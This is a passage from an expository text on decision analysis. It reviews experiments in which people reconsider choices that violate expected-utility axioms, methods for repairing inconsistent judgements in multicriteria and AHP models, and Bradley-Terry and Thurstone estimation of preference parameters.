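The 237 students who attended both sessions revised 46.0% of their inconsistent pairs to make them consistent, but changed only 1.9% of the placebo pairs. The placebo rate is far below the 16% of choices that people reversed in Birnbaum's repeated questions, presumably because the students could see their earlier answers. The table shows how often the students' choices depended on a feature that expected utility theory treats as irrelevant.

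| Feature that should not matter | Initial choices | End of first session | End of second session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage chances or the equivalent single chances | 26.1% | 10.4% | 8.9% |
| Choosing step by step or between whole plans | 24.1% | 14.5% | 11.0% |
| Describing a plan by its decisions or by the resulting gambles | 22.1% | 10.1% | 8.1% |
| Seeing events that could have happened but did not | 12.9% | 5.9% | 3.8% |
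| Deciding before or after learning which event occurs | 12.3% | 9.1% | 6.1% |
| Whether the plan includes an earlier choice between safe and risky investments | 13.9% | 17.2% | 14.2% |
| All six | 22.4% | 11.0% | 8.4% |

Cycles fell even more sharply, from 38.1% of the possible number to 5.3%. Some of the improvement from the first session had worn off by the start of the second, when the overall inconsistency rate was 15.1%. Reconciliation then reduced it again. The students probably hadn't memorised their answers, because the decline also appeared among those who saw different amounts of money the second time. Benjamin and colleagues think the students had learned to try harder to avoid inconsistencies.

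The exception in the table is the axiom Irrelevance of Counterfactual Choices, under which an earlier chance to take a safe investment should not affect later choices between risky ones. People who turned down the safe investment might use its payoff as a reference point and see anything below it as a loss. But Benjamin and colleagues found that a simple model of this predicts more risk-taking, while the students' final choices shifted towards risk and towards caution about equally often. The violations may reflect real preferences for some students, but nobody has a good explanation of what those preferences are.

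The placebo result shows that asking people to reconsider doesn't make them change their answers indiscriminately. It reveals less about whether they want to appear consistent. Someone who wants to impress the experimenter by seeming consistent will revise a conflicting pair and leave a matching pair alone, just as someone who sincerely accepts the axiom would. Benjamin and colleagues propose better placebos for future studies, such as giving different options the same label to see whether people match the labels, or asking people whether they want to undo a revision.

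The students said they had chosen what the experimenters wanted in 0.6% of the cases where they revised an answer and 2.6% of the cases where they declined to. These self-reports are only weak evidence about demand effects, but they don't suggest a strong effect.

### Endorsing the axiom first

Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people whether they wanted to follow an axiom before testing whether they did. Their 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, saw each axiom as a rule illustrated with coloured circles. For each rule, participants could have it applied to a choice between unknown gambles or make the choice themselves. If the experimenters drew that decision for payment, they applied the rule for anyone who had adopted it and asked everyone else to choose.

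The six axioms included transitivity, independence and first-order stochastic dominance. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that someone who picks A from A, B and C also picks A from A and B. Branch independence requires that if two gambles share an outcome with the same probability, replacing that outcome with the same new one in both gambles leaves the choice unchanged. Consistency requires the same choice whenever the same pair appears.

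Participants adopted the axioms about 85% of the time. To check for blind rule-following, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that chooses C over A for someone who prefers A to B and B to C. Participants adopted these control axioms about 10% of the time.

Adopting an axiom did not make people more likely to obey it. In gambles that earlier researchers had used to produce violations, people violated axioms they had adopted 30% of the time and axioms they had not adopted 24% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experimenters then showed participants each conflict between a gamble choice and an axiom they had adopted. Participants could change their gamble choices, renounce the axiom, do both or do nothing.

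| Axiom | Violations | Changed gambles to fit | Renounced the axiom | Left the conflict | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% | 8% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% | 2% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% | 5% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% | 1% |
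| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| All six control axioms | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck also report a figure of 79% from the same revisions. Participants changed their gambles to fit the axiom in 218 of the 468 violations (47%) and renounced the axiom in another 59. The 79% is the share of these 277 resolved conflicts in which participants changed their gambles. It shows which side people usually took when they resolved a conflict, but it leaves out the cases in which they changed nothing.

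Some participants may have left conflicts unresolved because they were tired. Participants did nothing in 31% of cases at the first opportunity to revise and 40% at the last, although this difference could be due to chance. In a version where people had to pay $1 to make their own choice instead of following a rule, the share rose from 33% to 65%. Nielsen and Rehbeck omitted placebo cases because they expected extra questions to worsen fatigue.

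They also tested independence online with 500 people. This time, participants changed their gambles in 31% of violations of the axiom and in 31% of violations of its opposite, a rule designed to be unappealing. These revisions therefore provide no evidence that people found independence more convincing than its opposite.

### Which axioms the result supports

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reproduced the published figures from the original data but objected to the statistical analysis because it treated several decisions by one person as independent and gave more weight to axioms with more questions. Stochastic dominance, for example, accounts for 194 of the 468 violations. If all six axioms are given equal weight, people changed their gambles in 57% of violations on average, instead of 47%.

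Bayle and colleagues gave equal weight to each axiom that a person had adopted and violated, and accounted for repeated observations of the same person. Across all axioms, people still revised their gambles more often to fit an axiom than to fit its opposite. When they tested each axiom separately, the difference was significant only for transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The other four axioms may still appeal to people. People changed their gambles in 79% of violations of consistency, but so few had adopted its opposite that there were only seven violations of the opposite to compare. The evidence against a special appeal is stronger for independence, because the online experiment also found no difference there.

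Bayle and colleagues then ran a preregistered online replication with 451 people, which used only one axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives. On average, people revised 21% of their violations of the axiom and 7% of their violations of its opposite. The corresponding figures in the original laboratory data were 71% and 17%, so the effect persisted but was much smaller. In the replication, 78% of people adopted the axiom and 51% adopted its opposite, so at least 29% adopted both. This suggests that many had not understood the rules or had not paid attention.

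They favour the explanation that people recognise violations of simple axioms more easily than violations of axioms that involve mixing gambles. They also suggest that people who keep violating independence are rejecting the axiom. These explanations differ because someone who can't see why two choices conflict hasn't rejected the axiom. An analyst could distinguish between them by asking people to explain the axiom in their own words before inviting them to revise their choices.

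Two larger experiments by Humphrey and Kruse, from 2024 and 2025, also found that violations of the independence axiom persist. Bayle and colleagues see this as confirming Slovic and Tversky's result. In the 2024 experiment, people who had violated the axiom read an argument for it, and people who had respected it read Allais's argument against it. About as many people abandoned the axiom as adopted it. If the experimenters had offered a revision only to violators, they would have recorded only the changes in favor of the axiom.

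### Regret as a reason for violating an axiom

People may also have a reason to violate an axiom they understand. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two gambles in which the same random number determines both payoffs.

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble F | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
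| Gamble G | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles have a 20% chance of paying €30. F also has a 42% chance of paying €9, compared with 38% for G, and otherwise each pays nothing. F therefore dominates G. But a person who chooses F has a 20% chance of getting nothing and learning that G would have paid €30, whereas a person who chooses G can miss out on at most €21.

Suppose a person's regret grows with the square of the money missed. The average regret from choosing F is 0.18 × 9² + 0.20 × 30² = 194.6. For G, it is 0.20 × 21² + 0.42 × 9² = 122.2. The average payoff of F is only 36 cents higher, so someone who wants to avoid large regrets could reasonably choose G. In a 1992 experiment using the same gambles, but with stakes in pounds and a third as large, 42% of 90 participants chose G.

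Regret can also lead to cycles. How much a person regrets choosing a gamble depends on which alternative they turned down, so a single number for each gamble can't capture it. Anyone who thinks such regret is a good reason for a choice will find transitivity less convincing than someone who cares only about the money.

Herweg and colleagues changed Nielsen and Rehbeck's design to give such reasons a fair chance. They called the rules "choice assistants", left out the control axioms, and let all participants revise their choices, including those who had not adopted an axiom or had never violated it. Their main analysis covers 237 participants in Bonn and four axioms: stochastic dominance, transitivity, branch independence and consistency. Their version of consistency requires people to treat two gambles alike if they offer the same payoffs with the same probabilities, even if the payoffs depend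 on different random numbers.

A violation counted as a mistake if the person changed the gamble choices to fit the axiom and endorsed the axiom at the end. It counted as intentional if the person kept violating the axiom and did not endorse it at the end. With 237 people and four axioms, there were 948 patterns of behaviour to classify.

| Classification | Patterns | Share of all patterns |
|---|---|---|
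| No violation at any stage | 561 | 59.2% |
| Intentional violation | 167 | 17.6% |
| Mistake | 73 | 7.7% |
| Unclear | 147 | 15.5% |

Roughly 70% of violations were intentional (167 of 240) if we count only the clear cases, and 43% if we include the unclear cases, which also contain a violation at some stage. Intentional violations significantly outnumbered mistakes for every axiom except stochastic dominance, where the two were about equally common.

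The label "intentional" also needs some caution, because it covers anyone who declined a choice assistant, violated the axiom and later changed nothing. These people may have rejected the axiom, but they may also have preferred to make their own decisions or not wanted to think about the questions again. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that people who agree with a rule have little reason to adopt it if they expect to follow it anyway.

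### Why the studies disagree

The two experiments differ in several ways, so we can't attribute the gap between their headline results to any one of them.

| | Nielsen and Rehbeck | Herweg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rules offered | Axioms, their opposites and meaningless rules | Axioms only |
| Average initial adoption of axioms | About 85% | 61% |
| Display | Separate lists of payoffs and probabilities | Payoffs tied to the same random number |
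| Who could revise | People who had adopted and violated an axiom | Everyone |
| Revision | One violation at a time | All choices related to an axiom together |
| Cases in the headline figure | 277 resolved violations | 240 clear patterns |
| Share in which people sided with the axiom | 79% | 30% |

Herweg and colleagues suspect that the control axioms made the ordinary axioms look better by comparison. Benjamin and colleagues make the related criticism that a simple general rule can be seductive when nothing on the screen reminds people why they might want to break it, and an absurd opposite gives them no such reason. Adoption of stochastic dominance differed little between the studies, at 90% with control axioms and 83% without. Adoption of branch independence was 82% with them and only 40% without, so the control axioms cannot have had the same effect on every ordinary axiom. Herweg and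 colleagues also worded the axioms more precisely, which may have made some of them less appealing.

How the gambles are displayed matters if people want to avoid regret, because with separate lists participants can't tell which payoff they would have received from the other gamble. Herweg and colleagues compared a table like the one above with a written version that also linked each payoff to particular random numbers. They found no systematic difference in violations or revisions, although earlier researchers had found much weaker regret effects with written descriptions. Avoiding regret is therefore a possible reason for the violations, but this comparison doesn't show that it was the main one.

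The gambles used in a study also affect how willing people are to revise their choices. Bayle and colleagues note that in two of Nielsen and Rehbeck's three tests of transitivity, one option was clearly better in both average payoff and the risk of a bad outcome. A violation there is probably a slip, and easy to recognise as one. Herweg and colleagues also tested transitivity, but they used gambles where earlier studies suggested that regret might influence people's choices, which made a different kind of violation likely.

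Restricting revisions to people who adopted an axiom accounts for only part of the gap. Based on the published rates, about 70 violations in Nielsen and Rehbeck's data came from people who had not adopted the axiom and so had no chance to revise. Even if we generously count all of these as intentional, along with the 59 cases in which people renounced an axiom, the 218 cases in which people changed their gambles would still make up about 63% of the total. That is more than twice the 30% found by Herweg and colleagues.

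### Whether revised choices deserve more authority

An analyst who replaces people's original answers with their revised ones assumes that the revised answers better reflect what they value. Nielsen and Rehbeck defend this assumption by arguing that people have strictly more information when they revise, because they can see the axiom and their earlier choices side by side. Benjamin and colleagues appeal to the philosophical view that a person's good depends on what they would prefer after full deliberation and without reasoning errors. Reconciliation doesn't reach that ideal, but it gives people more time to think and another chance to correct errors.

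Benjamin and colleagues also offer some evidence that students did not eliminate contradictions arbitrarily. If they had, they would have had no reason to settle on the same choices weeks apart. Their initial choices matched across the two sessions 68.1% of the time and their final choices 72.2% of the time, compared with about 49% for random choices. The increase is small but statistically clear. It suggests that reconciliation removed some random error, although students' choices would also match more often if they used the same shortcut in both sessions to make their answers consistent. Benjamin and colleagues tested several simple shortcuts and found little support for them.

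Consistent choices can still be wrong, since a person can resolve a three-way cycle in favour of any of the options. Even if reflection brings people closer to ideal conditions, their choices may not move closer to the ones they would make under those conditions. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge this problem but found no sign that further rounds of reconsideration reversed the earlier changes. They also cite research in which asking people to justify their reasoning helped with classroom mathematics but worsened performance on tasks that depend on insight or feeling.

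Revised choices may also reflect deference to a rule. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, participants took a test of cognitive reflection, whose questions tempt people to give an intuitive but wrong answer. Those with below-average scores changed their gambles to fit independence in 36% of cases and renounced the axiom in 17%. For those with above-average scores, the figures were 27% and 30%. If people accepted independence mainly because they had thought carefully, we would expect the opposite pattern. The evidence is only correlational, and Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that some people may instead use axioms to help with difficult decisions.

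Another difficulty is that people revise their choices for different reasons. In 45.7% of cases in the retirement experiment, students said their original answer had been a mistake, but in 38.4% they said that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both as support for the axiom. On the constructivist view Mousseau describes, however, a student who gives the second reason has formed a new preference, and the original answer may have been accurate at the time.

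Humphrey and Kruse's experiment raises a similar problem, because what people chose after reflection depended partly on which argument they had read. An analyst who treats choices made after one-sided advice as authoritative lets whoever selected the advice influence the inferred preferences. Showing everyone both arguments would reduce this problem, but one argument might still be longer, clearer or more persuasive than the other.

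A better test would compare original and revised choices with what the same people do later, when no experimenter is asking them to be consistent. Benjamin and colleagues propose checking whether real decisions move towards the revised answers, but they had no such data.

Until such evidence exists, the analyst should keep both sets of answers and use the stated reasons to decide between them. If someone misread a question, the revised answer should replace the original. If the questions changed what they want, the revised answer describes their current preference, and combining it with the original would mix two preferences. If they stand by both answers because they want to avoid regret, the analyst needs a model that includes the rejected alternative, since a utility function for money alone would misrepresent their preference.

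## Resolving contradictions by calculation

An analyst has to find a contradiction before asking the decision maker to reconsider it. A conflict between two choices is easy to see, but several statements can also conflict as a group even when any two of them are compatible. Software can locate such conflicts and list the changes that would remove them. Some programs also make the changes without asking the decision maker.

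### Answers as constraints on weights

Multicriteria decision analysis helps people compare options that differ on several criteria, such as salary, holiday and commute. In a simple version, each option has a score on each criterion, and its overall value is a weighted average of the scores. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1.

People rarely know their weights, but analysts can infer limits on them from other answers. Suppose someone prefers a job that scores 80 on salary and 40 on holiday to one with the same commute that scores 50 and 70. Then 80w₁ + 40w₂ > 50w₁ + 70w₂, which simplifies to w₁ > w₂. This is a linear constraint, because it only adds and compares multiples of the weights. The answers are coherent under this model if at least one set of weights satisfies all the constraints.

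Suppose the person makes three statements: salary has a weight of at least 0.5, holiday weighs at least as much as salary, and commute has a weight of at least 0.1. The first two statements require salary and holiday to weigh at least 0.5 each, which leaves nothing for commute because the weights must total 1. Dropping any one of the three statements restores a solution.

| Statement dropped | Weights still possible | Example (salary, holiday, commute) |
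|---|---|---|
| Salary is at least 0.5 | Many | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 |
| Holiday is at least as high as salary | Many | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Commute is at least 0.1 | One set only | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

The choice of repair can change the recommendation. Suppose job X scores 10 points higher than job Y on salary, 11 points lower on holiday and the same on commute. If we drop the holiday statement, X wins under every remaining set of weights, because its salary advantage is worth at least 5 points and its holiday disadvantage at most 4.4. If we drop the commute statement, Y wins by half a point. If we drop the salary statement, Y is never worse than X. The calculation finds all three repairs but doesn't show which statement was wrong.

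### Listing the smallest repairs

*Resolving inconsistencies among constraints on the parameters of an MCDA model* (Mousseau, Figueira and colleagues, 2003) presents a method for interviews in which people add one statement at a time. If a new statement leaves the system without a solution, removing it always restores one, so the method looks for alternatives among the older statements. It lists sets of statements whose removal would also restore a solution, starting with the smallest and continuing up to a size the analyst chooses, and leaves out any set that contains a smaller repair. Larger sets are worth listing because a person might rather give up two unimportant statements than one important one.

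One of two algorithms for resolving contradictions attaches a switch to each older statement. Turning a switch on cancels its statement, and the algorithm looks for a repair that turns on as few switches as possible. After finding one, it adds a rule that excludes that repair and solves the problem again.

The other algorithm uses only linear programming, which maximises a weighted sum under linear constraints. Suppose the commute statement came last. The algorithm finds the highest commute weight that the two older statements allow, which is 0. Both statements are at their limits, so both are candidates for removal. Removing the salary statement would let the commute weight rise to 1, and removing the holiday statement would let it rise to 0.5. Both exceed the required 0.1, so each removal is a repair. If a removal had not been enough, the algorithm would have tried removing another limiting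 statement as well. It can ignore statements that are not at their limits, because removing only those would not raise the maximum.

Mousseau and colleagues illustrate the method with data adapted from a bank and with invented answers. The task is to sort 39 firms into five categories, from 1 (high risk of failure) to 5 (low risk), using seven criteria. In Electre Tri, the sorting method they use, a firm qualifies for a category if the criteria on which it meets the category's standard have a total weight of at least λ, the cutting level.

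The person has already said that criterion 3 weighs at least as much as criterion 4 and that firm 1 belongs in category 5. They now want to put firm 31 in category 2. Firm 1 qualifies for category 5 only if

w₄ + w₅ + w₆ ≥ λ.

Firm 31 stays out of category 3 only if

w₁ + w₃ + w₅ + w₆ + w₇ < λ.

Together, these imply w₄ > w₁ + w₃ + w₇, so criterion 4 must weigh more than criterion 3, which contradicts the earlier statement. Few people would notice the contradiction by reading the statements. The program finds it among twelve removable constraints and reports that dropping any one of the three statements would resolve it.

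In the example, the person softens the newest statement by allowing firm 31 to be in category 2 or 3. To see why firm 39 can only be in category 4, they then add a trial statement that it belongs in category 3. This produces a conflict with the placement of firm 1 and with a statement that criterion 2 weighs at least as much as criterion 6. Firm 1 is involved in both this conflict and the earlier one, so its placement is worth checking, but a correct answer can also conflict with two wrong ones.

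### Relaxing answers and using confidence

Deleting a placement often discards more information than necessary. *Dealing with inconsistent judgments in multiple criteria sorting models* (Mousseau, Dias and Figueira, 2006) extends the method so that it can instead widen the range of categories a placement allows. The extended method also lets people say how confident they are in each answer.

Their example has 11 placements that no set of weights can reproduce. The smallest repair widens five of them. One of the five is option 35, which the repair would also allow in category 3, although the person placed it in category 1 or 2 and is absolutely confident about that.

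When the program takes confidence into account, it first looks for repairs that change only the least confident answers. There are none in this example, so it also allows changes to answers with medium confidence. The first repair on the new list leaves option 35 unchanged but widens seven placements instead of five.

Mousseau and colleagues also describe a penalty method, in which the person sets a penalty for changing an answer at each confidence level. The program then ranks repairs by their total penalty. Changing one confident answer can therefore rank above changing many doubtful ones, which the strict ordering never allows.

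Stated confidence is an imperfect guide to which answer is wrong. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, people rated the preferences they reversed as just as strong as the ones they didn't. Even if every answer is right, the system may have no solution because the model is too restrictive. For example, no additive utility function fits the sandwich ranking in the first section. Mousseau and colleagues recommend changing the model if the person stands by all the answers.

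### Ratio judgements

In the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty introduced in 1977, people say how many times more important or preferable one item is than another. The answers usually range from 1 (equal) to 9, and the reverse comparison gets the reciprocal. Perfectly consistent judgements multiply, so if A is twice B and B is four times C, A must be eight times C.

Suppose a person gives the first two of these judgements but says that A and C are equal.

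| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1/2 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1/4 | 1 |

Saaty's method gives A, B and C weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. To see where these come from, we can estimate A's weight from each entry in A's row by multiplying the entry by the weight of the item A is compared with. The estimates are 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 from A itself, 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 from B and 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 from C. They add up to 1.4, which is 3.5 times A's weight. The estimates in the other two rows also add up to 3.5 times the weight of their item. This multiple is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, λmax. If the judgements were consistent, all three estimates in a row would be equal and the multiple would be exactly 3.

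The consistency index measures how far the eigenvalue exceeds the number of items, n:

(λmax − n)/(n − 1) = (3.5 − 3)/2 = 0.25.

The consistency ratio is the consistency index divided by the random index, which is the average index of randomly filled matrices of the same size. For three items, the random index is 0.58, so the ratio here is about 0.43. Analysts usually accept a ratio of 0.10 or less.

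The weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 contradict all three judgements. They make A as important as B rather than twice as important, B twice as important as C rather than four times, and A twice as important as C rather than equal to it. Someone who judged A equal to B, and each of them twice as important as C, would get the same weights with a consistency ratio of 0.

### Criticism of the 0.10 limit

Without a limit, people have no guidance about when to revise their judgements, but the choice of 0.10 is hard to justify. *Size Independence of Consistency Index for Pairwise Comparison Matrices* (Obata and Shiraishi, 2026) reports that Saaty first applied the limit to the consistency index, without a theoretical basis, and later to the ratio. Obata and Shiraishi question whether the same ratio represents the same degree of consistency in matrices of different sizes. *On reducing inconsistency of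 pairwise comparison matrices below an acceptance threshold* (Bozóki, Fülöp and Poesz, 2013) notes that Saaty later proposed stricter limits of 0.05 for three items and 0.08 for four.

If the person in our example changed "A equals C" to "A is three times C", the ratio would fall to 0.09, which is within the usual limit, even though the other judgements imply that A is eight times C. To meet the stricter limit, they would have to say that A is about four times C.

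*Inconsistency in the analytic hierarchy process under data uncertainties* (2026) takes a more principled approach to a different index. It calculates how often random matrices would pass a given limit and adjusts the limit to the number of experts. Simulating random choices to set a cut-off for the efficiency index follows the same reasoning.

The ratio can also hide a serious conflict because it averages over the whole matrix. Ishizaka and Siraj (2020), in *Interactive consistency correction in the analytic hierarchy process to preserve ranks*, give a matrix of five items with a ratio of 0.07. In this matrix, b is twice a and equal to e, which implies that a is half of e, but the direct judgement is that a is four times e. The method ranks a above b, contrary to the direct judgement between them, and the order reverses if the analyst removes e. As *On Inconsistency Indices and Inconsistency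 Axioms in Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) points out, an index based on the largest conflict would be more useful for finding the judgement to revise.

Bana e Costa and Vansnick, in *A critical analysis of the eigenvalue method used to derive priorities*, argue that the weights should at least preserve the order of the judgements. If someone says that one item dominates another more strongly than a third dominates a fourth, the first pair's weights should have the larger ratio. In one of their examples, the judgements require both

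w₁/w₃ > w₂/w₄ and w₃/w₄ > w₁/w₂.

Multiplying the two inequalities gives w₁/w₄ > w₁/w₄, so no weights can preserve the order, yet the consistency ratio is only 0.03. In three other examples, with ratios from 0.05 to 0.08, weights that preserve the order exist, but Saaty's method does not find them. A low ratio therefore does not show that such weights exist or that the method has found them.

Ishizaka and Siraj reply that the reversals come from the inconsistent judgements, not from the eigenvalue method. Reversals do require inconsistency, since Saaty's weights reproduce consistent judgements exactly. But in those three examples other weights would have avoided the reversals, so the method is partly responsible.

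### Automatic correction of judgements

In the three-item example, changing any one judgement can make the matrix perfectly consistent.

| Original judgement | Replacement | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is twice B | B is four times A | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| B is four times C | C is twice B | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| A equals C | A is eight times C | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.08 |

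One repair ranks B first, another ranks A and C joint first, and the third ranks A first. All three reduce the consistency ratio to 0, so a program cannot use the ratio to choose between them.

Bozóki and colleagues use calculation more cautiously. Their program finds the fewest judgements that would have to change to bring the matrix within the limit, so the analyst can ask about only those. If a few changes are enough, the person may have been inattentive or someone may have recorded an answer wrongly. The repair fails if the person insists on the original answers.

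Experiments give little support to fully automatic correction. In *Are inconsistent decisions better*, a 2009 study by Linares, 18 graduate students compared cars, and an algorithm then removed the intransitivities from their comparisons. According to *Comparing inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices depending on entries*, most students said the corrected results did not represent their preferences better.

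In *Are inconsistent decision better*, Ishizaka and Antoniades compared automatic correction with letting people revise their most inconsistent judgements. Sixty-two participants compared ways of travelling to Gatwick airport and the distances of five cities from Portsmouth. The distances have correct answers, so the researchers could measure errors. The table gives the average error in each city's weight in percentage points, where the five weights add up to 100%.

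| Weights | Cardiff | London | Edinburgh | Southampton | Liverpool | Mean of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.7 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| Revised by the person | 8.2 | 5.8 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| Corrected automatically | 14.0 | 8.9 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 7.0 |

Automatic correction gave the largest error for every city, and letting people revise their own answers made little difference. On the travel question, only the participants could say what they preferred. Twelve chose the original ranking, 13 the revised one and 14 the automatic one, without knowing how each had been calculated. The distance results show that making judgements consistent can make them less accurate, but they are weaker evidence about preferences. The travel results don't show that any of the three methods is better.

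### Removing the fewest arrows

With pairwise choices, the usual calculation removes the fewest arrows needed to break every cycle. This is the same as finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest choices. Once no cycles remain, we can list the options so that every remaining arrow points down. The removed arrows must all point up, because we could have kept any that pointed down.

Suppose a person chooses A over B, B over C, C over A, B over D, and D over A. These choices form two cycles, A-B-C and A-B-D, which both include the choice of A over B. Removing that choice breaks both cycles and ranks B first and A last. If we dealt with each cycle separately, we might remove "C over A" and then "D over A", which would discard two choices instead of one and rank A first.

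These overlaps make the problem hard. A computer can quickly tell whether any cycle exists, but the best arrow to remove from one cycle depends on the other cycles. In 1972, Richard Karp showed that the general problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Ten options have only 3.6 million possible orders, so a computer can check them all, but twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Better algorithms don't need to try every order, but their running time can still grow extremely fast, so analysts with large data sets often settle for a repair that may not be the smallest.

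Weighting each arrow by the number of answers behind it can change which arrows the repair removes. If the person chose A over B three times out of three and made each of the other choices once, removing the arrow from A to B would discard three answers. Removing the arrows from C and D to A would discard only two, so the weighted repair puts A first. Weighting by confidence works in the same way. Repeated answers should get extra weight only if their errors are independent.

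### When to repair without asking

Removing the fewest arrows is statistically justified if the person has one fixed ranking and each answer has the same independent probability e of being wrong, with e below one half. A ranking that contradicts k of n answers then has likelihood eᵏ(1 − e)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which is highest when k is lowest. If error rates differ, the analyst should weight each answer by ln((1 − e)/e), so an answer with a 10% error rate counts about 2.6 times as much as one with a 30% error rate.

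Even the most probable repair may be wrong. Suppose someone with Birnbaum's error rates (12% for A and B, 13% for B and C, 6% for A and C) chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, and all six strict rankings were equally likely beforehand. The most probable repair reverses the choice between B and C, because that question has the highest error rate. The resulting ranking (C, A, B) has only a 38% chance of being correct, compared with 35% for the ranking (B, C, A). An analyst who reported only the repaired ranking would probably be reporting the wrong one.

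Automatic repair is easier to defend when the choice of repair doesn't affect the conclusion. Suppose job X scores 10 points higher than job Y on salary and 30 higher on commute, but 2 lower on holiday. X then wins under every set of weights allowed by any of the three repairs in the first example, so the analyst can recommend X without deciding which statement was wrong.

Whether a calculated repair is good enough also depends on what the model is for. *An aggregation/disaggregation approach to obtain robust conclusions with ELECTRE TRI* (Dias, Mousseau and colleagues, 2002) distinguishes between models that only have to reproduce a set of examples and models that people build while revising their examples, much as Mousseau separates the descriptivist and constructivist views. A repair that improves predictions is useful for predicting a person's choices even when it misidentifies the mistake,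 but if the aim is to advise the person, the repair is only a suggestion until they accept it.

A program invents a preference when it imposes a ranking on someone who doesn't have one. The adviser in the earlier example has a different ranking on each teaching day, and a person who wants to avoid regret may have a stable cycle. In both cases the program would treat an accurate answer as an error and return a ranking that looks as reliable as any other.

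*An Overview and Comparison of Axiomatization Structures Regarding Inconsistency Indices' Properties* (2024) notes that in many applications the comparisons come from outside data and can't be reconsidered. The analyst may then have to choose a way to repair the contradictions, but should keep the original comparisons and report any other repairs that fit about as well and lead to a different result.

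## Estimating preference parameters

After resolving the contradictions, or deciding to treat them as noise, the analyst estimates the numbers that describe the preference. The simplest are scores, one for each option. Scores for three jobs don't help to predict how someone would judge a fourth. Predicting that requires estimating attribute weights instead, such as the value of an extra €1,000 of salary or an extra day of holiday.

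For gambles, the analyst usually estimates how strongly the utility function for money curves. A common formula is

u(x) = x^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ),

with u(x) = ln x when γ is 1. The parameter γ is the person's relative risk aversion. An even chance of €10 or €40 is worth €25 for certain to someone with a γ of 0, who cares only about the average payoff. It is worth €20 if γ is 1 and €16 if γ is 2.

### Random utility models

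People often change their answers when a question is repeated, so a model for estimation has to predict how often they make each choice. A random utility model adds an error to each option's utility and assumes that the person chooses the option with the highest total. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) criticises the standard version, in which the errors are independent and have the same distribution for every option.

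The formula for the choice probabilities depends on that distribution. Thurstone's model, from 1927, uses normally distributed errors and gives

P(A over B) = Φ((u(A) − u(B))/(σ√2)),

where σ is the standard deviation of each error and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The Bradley-Terry model follows from a slightly skewed distribution, known as type I extreme value, and gives

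P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^(−λ(u(A) − u(B)))).

The precision λ is higher when there is less noise. If λ is 1, the log-odds equal the difference in utility, as in the earlier sections. Economists call the two versions probit and logit.

To fit either model, the analyst writes the probability of the observed answers as a function of the unknown parameters. If A beats B in 8 of 10 trials, for example, that pair contributes P⁸(1 − P)², where P is the model's probability that A beats B. The product over all pairs is the likelihood, which the analyst maximises. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the answers are independent, which may be wrong if a person's preferences drift during the session.

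### What choices cannot identify

A parameter is identified if unlimited data of the given kind would determine its value. The zero point of utility is not identified, because only differences in utility affect the choice probabilities. Analysts therefore set one option's utility to 0 or require the utilities to sum to 0.

The scale of utility is not identified separately from the noise, because doubling every utility and halving λ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Researchers usually set λ to 1, so the scores measure differences in utility relative to the noise.

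Suppose an analyst compares two people. The first person's log-odds of choosing a job rise by 0.4 for each extra €1,000 of salary and by 0.2 for each extra day of holiday. For the second, the figures are 0.2 and 0.1. The ratio of the weights is identified, so the analyst can conclude that both people value a day of holiday at €500. But the analyst can't conclude that the first person cares twice as much about both salary and holiday, because the second may simply answer less reliably.

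### A fit with three pairs

Suppose a person chooses between each pair of three options, A, B and C, ten times. They choose A over B 8 times, B over C 8 times, and A over C 6 times. The majority choices are transitive and rank A first, B second and C third.

In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C. Both are 4 to 1, so the model implies odds of 16 to 1 for A over C, or a probability of 94%. Thurstone's model implies 95%. The observed share is 60%, so no set of scores in either model can match all three pairs exactly.

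At the maximum likelihood estimate, the expected number of wins for each option equals the number it actually won. A won 14 of its 20 trials, B won 10 and C won 6. These totals are symmetrical, so the scores are d, 0 and −d, and the condition for A is

10 × P(A over B) + 10 × P(A over C) = 14.

The solution is d = 0.58, which gives 6.4 expected wins over B and 7.6 over C. The model therefore predicts 64%, 64% and 76%, while the observed rates are 80%, 80% and 60%, so every prediction is off by 16 percentage points. Thurstone's model gives the same three predictions to the nearest percentage point, so changing the shape of the error distribution doesn't help.

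Because the fit uses only total wins, very different answers can produce the same scores. Each of the three people in the table gets scores of 0.58, 0 and −0.58.

| A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | Majority choices | Misfit statistic | Chance of a misfit this large if the model is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | Transitive | 0.2 | 63% |
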